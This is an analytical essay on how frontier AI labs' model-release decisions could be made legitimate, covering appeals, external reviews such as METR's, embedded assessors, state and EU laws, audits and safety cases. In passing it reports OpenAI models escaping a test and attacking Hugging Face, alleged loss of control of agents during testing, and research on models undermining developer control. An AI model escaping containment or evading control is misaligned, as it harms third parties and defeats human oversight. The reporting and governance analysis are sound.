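Someone outside a lab usually has nobody to argue with, unlike the Superalignment researchers, who could at least argue with the people who refused them chips. Suppose a virologist in the farmer's country finds that the biology model's safeguards, which the lab tested only in English, fail in her language. She can post her results online and hope that someone at the lab reads them, but the appeals condition requires that she be able to put her evidence to someone with the power to change the decision.

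Whether a channel gives her that depends on who may use it, on what grounds, who hears the case and how soon, whether the decision is put on hold in the meantime, and whether the people hearing the case can overturn it. A channel that does well on most of these can still be useless because of one. The table compares the main channels at Anthropic and OpenAI with NICE's appeal and with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

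| Channel | Who can start it | Grounds | Who hears it | Does the decision wait? | Can they overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE appeal | Listed organisations | Unfair process, excess of powers, unreasonable result | A mostly independent panel | Yes | No, but they can send it back |
| Anthropic staff report | Employees | Breach of the company's policy | Executives, and the board in serious cases | No rule requires it | Yes |
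| External review at Anthropic | Anthropic or its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Weak evidence or reasoning in a Risk Report | Outside experts | No | No |
| OpenAI embedded assessment | OpenAI, by agreement | Questions agreed with OpenAI | Outside experts | No rule requires it | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Users and Meta | Conflict with Meta's rules and values or with human rights | Outside members | No | Yes, for the post in question |

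None of the AI companies' channels in the table is open to the virologist. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards, comes closest. If the lab admitted her to its programme, she could submit her evidence and might get the flaw fixed. But the farmer could not use the programme to object that the lab should not have taken the risk at all.

### Complaints from inside Anthropic

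Employees are better placed to object because they can see the evidence. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all regular staff, who were entitled to the unredacted report until July 2026. An employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask Anthropic informally about a possible violation before making a report.

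The grounds for a report are narrow, however. Anthropic's policy sets no level of risk at which the company must refuse to release a model, so an employee who considers a release reckless may have no breach to report. She can still criticise the draft Risk Report. Anthropic collects internal comments on the draft and sends them to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve it, and later to the board and the trust. This gives her a real hearing, although the report may cover models that customers are already using. If she loses the argument, she can raise her concern publicly, because Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop her.

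### Outside reviewers and the trust

Anthropic also asks outsiders to review its Risk Reports. It chooses the reviewers but must consult the board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience with how safety tests can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there, and Anthropic aims to avoid organisations that depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation.

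Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, but it can split a report among several reviewers so that nobody outside the company reads all of it. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of its redactions to the public version. They must protect confidential details but are otherwise free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct.

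The timing of the review is a bigger problem than the reviewers' access. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before the board and the trust receive it, and the reviewers may get it up to a week after that. A reviewer who finds a serious error will therefore probably find it after the decision. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, which would help. But its policy doesn't oblige anyone to answer the reviewers or follow their recommendations.

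In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if the executives see no need for one and no model has crossed a threshold. But the trust depends on Anthropic's briefings to know what to ask about, and the review may be private. The virologist has no formal way to ask the trust to request a review on her behalf.

### METR and the doubling of progress

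The fullest challenge so far came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It concerned Anthropic's research threshold, which can be triggered if Anthropic has observed or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automated research is plausibly a major cause.

In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

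METR had much more direct access to the evidence the next time. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic had invited them while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

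According to the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic expressed less confidence about this in the private version, as Brinsa described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

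The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters only because of where the threshold is. Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate but left out the possibility that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the "early warning threshold".

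METR also estimated that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval for this main estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Progress has probably sped up, but these figures cannot show whether the speedup was above or below a factor of 2 in July.

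Readers cannot narrow the range themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The farmer might accept this reason, since a faster race could endanger him too. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently but had no chance to examine it.

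On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede METR's point about July. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the five-day gap does not prove it. Anthropic had its own data, and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose this.

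This had serious defects as an appeal. METR needed an invitation, nobody had to rule on its objections, and it published them 113 days after 15 July. But it did put an informed disagreement on the public record, which nobody could have done using only the public report.

Anthropic's declaration also affects later challenges, because the company must now get an external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers models past the threshold. Before the declaration, Anthropic could avoid this duty by deciding that it had not crossed the threshold, which was the judgement METR questioned.

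### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots that let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months to examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors may find reasons to oppose a release, but none of them has the job of hearing objections to one.

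The rules for disputes do resemble an appeals process. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to their contact at OpenAI. They can then escalate it to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, and if that is not enough, they can raise it with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

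This route is valuable because an assessor who finds something alarming can reach a committee with the power to halt a release. Delaware's attorney general obtained the terms that grant this power when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes safety and security as the narrow domain where the nonprofit kept total control. However, the dispute procedure covers only the conditions of the assessors' work. The committee has no duty to give a public ruling if Transluce thinks a model is unsafe.

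OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not see Transluce's findings on an unreleased model in time to object to its release.

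OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but thinks they fall short of the promise, and many safety researchers told NPR the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. A six-week pilot can't provide those, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

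Limits on access may matter more than limits on publication. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. A company that controls the evidence can prevent its assessors from reaching a finding that it would otherwise have to dispute.

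### A board that can overrule the company

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a technology company can give outsiders the power to make binding decisions. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Board in 2020 and paid for it through a separate trust. A user who has exhausted the company's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision to remove a post or to leave someone else's post up. If the Board takes the case and overturns the decision, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law.

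The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook referred the case to the Board. In May the Board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board had made the company follow its own rules in a politically important case, which no outside body can do at a frontier lab.

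Even so, the Board had to rely on Facebook for information, and Facebook declined to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how the platform's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The Board chooses its cases and hears only a tiny share of those users submit. Its recommendations on general policy are not binding, although Meta must respond to them. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of fact-checking in the United States in January 2025, the Board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily.

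A similar board for AI would have far fewer cases and could hear all the important ones, because a lab makes only a handful of major releases each year. But blocking a release could cost a lab billions of dollars, while restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. A lab would therefore be much less willing to give a board the power to block releases, and more tempted to withdraw that power after losing a case.

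### Who speaks for the public?

External reviewers are supposed to be disinterested, which makes them good judges of whether 1 in 100,000 is a sensible estimate, but they have no special standing to decide whether the farmer should bear that risk. The trust and the Safety and Security Committee have duties to the public, but the farmer did not choose their members and cannot ask them for a hearing. A board of outsiders would have the same problem if the lab picked its members.

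NICE deals with part of this problem by letting national patient groups appeal. The equivalents for the biology model might be public health agencies, hospital associations and disaster relief charities, including some from countries where the lab sells nothing. They could bring the virologist's evidence or the farmer's complaint that he bears the danger without benefiting. They would need to see enough of the evidence to make a case, perhaps through an expert who had read the private report.

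Labs could reasonably worry that rivals would fund appeals to delay their models. Drug companies already use NICE's appeals to defend their own products. A lab could require appellants to disclose their funders and let an independent person reject weak cases quickly, as NICE does. But it should not limit appeals to technical errors, because the farmer may accept every number in the Risk Report and still object to the exchange.

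### Appeals after a release

All of this may come too late if the model is already in use. How much that matters depends partly on whether the lab can withdraw the model. Suppose the biology model's benefits and risks are spread evenly over a year, and an appeal takes 30 days and always reaches the right answer. If the lab's estimate is correct, the release saves a net 40 lives over the year, so delaying it until the appeal is decided would save about 3.3 fewer lives (40 × 30 ÷ 365). If the true chance of an outbreak is 1 in 10,000, the release causes a net loss of 50 lives over the year.

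When the lab runs the model on its own computers, it can release the model at once and withdraw it if the appeal succeeds. If the lab was wrong to release it, waiting would have prevented only 30 days of harm, or about 4.1 deaths (50 × 30 ÷ 365). Waiting is therefore better only if the probability that the lab is wrong exceeds 44 percent (3.3 ÷ 7.4). When people can download the model, the lab cannot withdraw it, so waiting would prevent all 50 deaths. Waiting is then better if the probability that the lab is wrong exceeds about 6 percent (3.3 ÷ 53.3).

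These figures include only expected deaths, so someone who especially wants to avoid disasters would wait at a lower probability of error, even for a model the lab could withdraw. Withdrawing the model can prevent a later outbreak, but it can't reverse deaths from an earlier one.

If a lab can withdraw a model, a review held soon after release can therefore count as an appeal, provided that the reviewers can order the withdrawal and there is no serious doubt about the lab's estimate. If there is serious doubt, or if anyone will be able to download the model, the lab has to hear the appeal before release.

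## Who could make a lab keep to the procedure?

A lab could promise to hear the virologist before releasing the biology model, then release it without hearing her. The enforcement condition requires that someone be able to notice this and act on it.

The enforcer has to check that the lab published its reasons, that fair-minded people could accept reasons of that kind, and that someone with the power to change the decision heard the objections. It does not have to decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outbreak is acceptable. The Court of Appeal took roughly this approach when it told NICE to reconsider strontium ranelate but left NICE to judge the drug's value. The enforcer still needs some judgement, because if it only checked that the documents existed, it would pass a lab whose published reason was to secure its managers' bonuses. It also needs access to the lab's records and a penalty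 that the lab would want to avoid.

### Rules a lab can rewrite

Under its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That limit is sensible, because a reviewer can establish whether a Risk Report came out on time, or whether the board received the staff's criticisms, without having to judge the biology. A separate external review of Risk Reports examines the evidence itself. But the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the procedural review's findings, and it sets no penalty for a bad result.

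Anthropic can also change the rules that the reviewer checks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can refuse to approve an external reviewer, but it cannot veto a new version of the policy.

Suppose the lab with the biology model has promised to hear appeals for 30 days before any release, and a rival then announces a similar model. On Monday the lab's board changes the rule so that appeals come after release, and on Tuesday the lab releases the model. At the end of the year the reviewer truthfully reports that the lab followed its policy. The lab kept its promise only until waiting might have let a rival release first, which is when the farmer most needed the promise kept.

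Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes added protections, such as the trust's right to request an external review, and others removed them, such as all regular staff's entitlement to the unredacted Risk Report. A policy about fast-moving technology has to change, and the appeals condition requires revision when new evidence arrives. Still, a yearly reviewer would have to judge Anthropic's conduct against rules that changed about every five weeks over that period.

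Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Employees and journalists can then spot Monday's change and ask why the board made it, and a board that expects to be asked may decide against it. But same-day notice leaves nobody time to object first, and the log need not include reasons. A stronger rule would require 30 days' notice and a published justification. It would also keep the old terms for any model already under assessment, so the lab in the example would have had to hear the virologist.

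Anthropic's policy says that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties, rather than the developers themselves, govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

### State laws

California has made some of the labs' promises legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Act also protects whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

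A lab can still rewrite its framework under the Act, but it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The board that changed its rule on Monday would have to give the public a reason, though possibly not until a month after the release.

One public dispute over the Act concerned OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet the Act's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI said it was confident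 it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not cover loss of control.

An enforcer could settle much of this by comparing two documents, which is the kind of work the enforcement condition calls for. But Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also described the law's main weakness when he said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Because the law holds companies to their own commitments, it encourages them to make vague ones. If OpenAI had promised only to assess risks appropriately, Johnston would have had much less to complain about.

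The law may also hold labs to documents that few people read. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that separate documents address legal requirements that go beyond it. OpenAI likewise has one framework for regulators and another that it calls the foundation of its approach. Someone who knows a lab's best-known promises may not know which of them a court would enforce.

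SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident of the summer. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, no disclosure rule applied, and the public found out because OpenAI announced it. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that took over someone's servers without touching confidential data might not count.

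The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September without waiting for an amendment, according to the California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

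No court has yet tested these allegations, but the case shows that a public enforcer, unlike METR, can demand records from an unwilling company. Obtaining them can still be hard. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers above the same $500 million revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could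 find broken promises that public documents don't reveal and that a watchdog like the Midas Project is therefore unlikely to find.

### Europe's stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum for one violation equals about 26 minutes of that lab's revenue. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the European market.

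Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. They can show this by following the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

The code requires better reasons than any of the American laws do. A company that signs must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria. It must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification and describe the conditions that would invalidate it. For the biology model, the lab might have to say that its justification holds only if the chance of an outbreak stays below 1 in 20,000.

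But the company still chooses the criteria, and the full justification goes to officials. The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The virologist also has no right to be heard. An independent scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so she could try to interest a panel member in her results, but nobody would have to answer her.

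### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

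The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

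Daniels and Sabin allowed voluntary regulation, so the Accord's lack of legal force does not by itself disqualify it. But the signatories have not agreed to obey anyone. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three more demanding proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which goes beyond enforcing a procedure because the regulator would make the final decision about each advanced model. But the regulator's approval would supply some of the public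 authority that a lab lacks when it exposes strangers to the risk of an outbreak.

Set against the four conditions, the measures already adopted look like this:

| Measure | Publicity | Relevance | Appeals | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, risk summaries and reasons for changes | No test of the reasons | Protection for whistleblowers, but no hearing for outsiders | Attorney general, with fines up to $1 million per violation |
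| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frameworks | No test of the reasons | No hearing for outsiders | State fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California's | No test of the reasons | No hearing for outsiders | Independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries, where necessary | Justification to officials under the company's own criteria | Expert panel can raise an alert | Commission, with fines up to 3 percent of turnover and power to withdraw models |
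| White House Accord | None required | None required | None required | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards |

None of these measures requires a lab to publish or justify how it divides its compute. The EU code comes closest, because it expects a company's management to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate resources, including computing power. An official could use this to question a lab that gave its safety team too few resources, but "appropriate" is about as vague as the "sufficient resources" in Anthropic's policy.

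SB 53 could indirectly cover a lab's compute commitment if the lab put a figure in its framework. If OpenAI had made its 20 percent pledge in its framework while the Act was in force, the attorney general might have been able to hold the company to it, but OpenAI's lawyers would probably have advised against including the figure.

### How much an audit can establish

Illinois and the White House are relying on auditors, but an audit can range from reading a company's documents to searching its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves.

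At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so even a good audit today could miss it.

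The second level would still be a large improvement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope. With that access, an auditor could have found out how much compute the Superalignment team asked for and how much it received. Audit findings would also lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which would suit a company that may rewrite its policy several times between annual reviews.

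A badly designed audit could be worse than none if it falsely reassured people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but the objection is right. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then reports favourably on them. Something close to this happened at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit.

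Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Several of the proposal's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so somebody outside these organisations should help write the standards.

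Even an excellent auditor would not hear the farmer's case. The proposed audits would test a lab's claims and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If the lab had never promised to consider how the biology model benefits people in his country, it could pass the audit without having considered those benefits.

### Capture and political override

One danger of public enforcement is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Frontier AI is prone to it because the labs employ many of the people who understand the technology and can offer a regulator's staff much better pay. OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident is a small example of how a company can shape the rules while asking for tougher ones.

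Capture is a weaker objection to enforcing a procedure than to licensing models. An official who decides whether the biology model is safe enough has to weigh uncertain evidence, and outsiders may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a favour. It is much easier to see whether the lab published its reasons or answered the virologist, so an official who overlooked a failure would be easier to catch. The exception is deciding whether the lab's reasons are relevant, which takes judgement, so an enforcer should publish its own reasons for that decision.

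Politicians can also override an enforcer, as British ministers did when they took control of NICE's threshold. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a summary in a database of AI policy, the White House has proposed that federal law displace state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal as of July. If it enacted the proposal without passing one of the stronger bills, American labs could lose their duties under state law and be left with the Accord.

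Voluntary rules are even more exposed to this danger, because a lab's board can change its policy in an afternoon. Ministers needed almost four months, a consultation and new regulations to take control of the threshold, which gave critics time to object.

A lab that promises to hear appeals before release may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, which gives it a respectable reason to break the promise. No lab can remove that reason alone, but a law that imposes the same delay on both largely does, at least among the labs it covers. Several enforcers are safer than one, because a company that wins over California officials still has to satisfy EU regulators. This duplicates some paperwork, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it.

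The farmer's own government has the least power. Europe can threaten to withdraw a model from its market, but the lab sells nothing in the farmer's country, so his government has no sales to restrict. Unless his government can reach an agreement with the countries where the labs operate, he depends on officials in California or Brussels to make the lab keep its promises, and those officials do not answer to him.

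## What would one release decision look like under all four conditions?

This example and its figures are imaginary. A lab has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and early tests put it close to the lab's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Hospitals and banks could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but criminals could use it to attack those systems. The lab could release the model to everyone now, offer it for three months to only 200 organisations that maintain important software, or hold it back for three months and use the chips it had reserved for customers to improve the safeguards.

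The lab's assessors estimate that a full release would benefit people outside the lab by $100 million a month. They are much less sure about the extra damage from attacks. Their best guess is $60 million a month, but it could be as low as $20 million or as high as $240 million. A limited release would bring 40 percent of the benefits and cause a tenth of the damage. Safety work during those three months would halve the damage from the later full release. If the lab delayed, it would have more compute for this work and could cut the damage by 60 percent.

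At the best guess, a limited release followed by a full one would be worth this much over the first year, in millions of dollars:

3 × (40 − 6) + 9 × (100 − 30) = 732

The same calculation for each option gives these net benefits:

| Option | Damage of $20 million a month | Damage of $60 million a month | Damage of $240 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +960 | +480 | −1,680 |
| Limited release, then full release | +924 | +732 | −132 |
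| Delay, then full release | +828 | +684 | +36 |

The lab should release now if the damage would be below $25 million a month, limit the release if it would be between $25 million and $100 million, and delay if it would be above $100 million. More testing might narrow the range of damage estimates. But two people who agreed on every figure could still disagree about whether to give up $48 million if the best guess is right to avoid losing $132 million if the worst estimate is right.

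### Borrowing from health care and nuclear power

The lab could adapt a sequence of steps that health bodies already have. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design* (Oortwijn, Jansen and Baltussen, 2021) turned A4R into a practical guide. A health body that follows the guide appoints a committee, settles the criteria, chooses which treatments to examine, and collects and judges the evidence on each. It then explains its decision, hears appeals and monitors the results. Health authorities in Ghana, Iran, Moldova, Pakistan and Ukraine have used the approach to revise what their systems cover.

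Oortwijn and her co-authors admit they have only anecdotal evidence that it makes decisions more legitimate. Bond (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Deliberative Processes for Healthcare Decision-Making*, objects that they based their advice on existing practices that nobody has evaluated well. He also worries that the discussions may turn into political bargaining.

The health guide has no equivalent of the safety case. Saunders rated a safety case well above an argument that no outsider had examined. Regulators often require operators of nuclear plants and railways to produce one before licensing them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. It has an objective (how safe the system must be), arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence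 for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the arguments hold). Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Buhl and her co-authors sketch a safety case for a frontier model. Its objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The biology model's 1 in 100,000 would be 100 times too high. Critics think safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review properly. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little evidence either way.

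Assigning someone to argue against a safety case should make false assurance less likely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments". OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, require a member of another team to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research manager can each veto the run, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

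OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Only senior staff have a veto, and the guidelines cover training rather than release. The lab in the example could keep the dissent report but needs outsiders to judge it.

### From the notice to the decision

Suppose a law requires the lab to complete the steps below before it releases a model near a threshold. The lab sends each document to a regulator on the day it is due, and the regulator can block the release if a step is missing. Day 1 is the start of final testing.

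| Step | Owner | Time | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the question and criteria | The board's safety committee | Four weeks before day 1 | Decision notice |
| Assess the evidence | A team independent of the product's managers | Days 1–21 | Safety case, assessment and dissent report |
| Judge the options | A panel of 13, including 7 outsiders | Days 22–27 | Minutes and votes |
| Publish a draft | The panel's chair | Day 28 | Draft decision with reasons and dissent |
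| Hear challenges | An independent challenge officer | Days 29–42 | Public log of challenges |
| Decide | The board's safety committee | Days 43–49 | Final decision and replies |
| Watch for triggers | A named monitoring lead | From release until the decision expires | Trigger list and monthly report |

The lab publishes a notice with its three options and the criteria for choosing among them, takes comments for two weeks, and fixes the criteria before testing starts. The panel will consider the full range of possible benefits and damage, irreversible harm, and whether the people at risk share the benefits. The notice also lists what the panel must ignore, such as the launch date and the lab's revenue.

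*Setting priorities in health care organizations* (Gibson, Martin and Singer, 2004) describes workshops in which board members and managers at three Canadian health care organisations wanted such a notice to also tell people at the outset about any "sacred cows" that the process could not touch. The lab should therefore say that the panel can't decide whether the lab builds such models at all.

**The assessment.** The product team writes the safety case because it knows the model best. The assessors rerun the main tests and estimate their own range for the possible damage. Someone from a third team writes the dissent report. The lab names the head of the assessment team so the public knows who is responsible. This would avoid the confusion that arose in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and OpenAI replied that the team still existed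 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Oortwijn and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 15 voting members, some chosen for their expertise and others for the interests they represent. A patient representative should speak for patients generally, not for those who want a particular drug. The lab's panel could likewise include people from a hospital, a bank and a country where the lab sells nothing, as well as security researchers. Members declare conflicts of interest before they join and again before every meeting.

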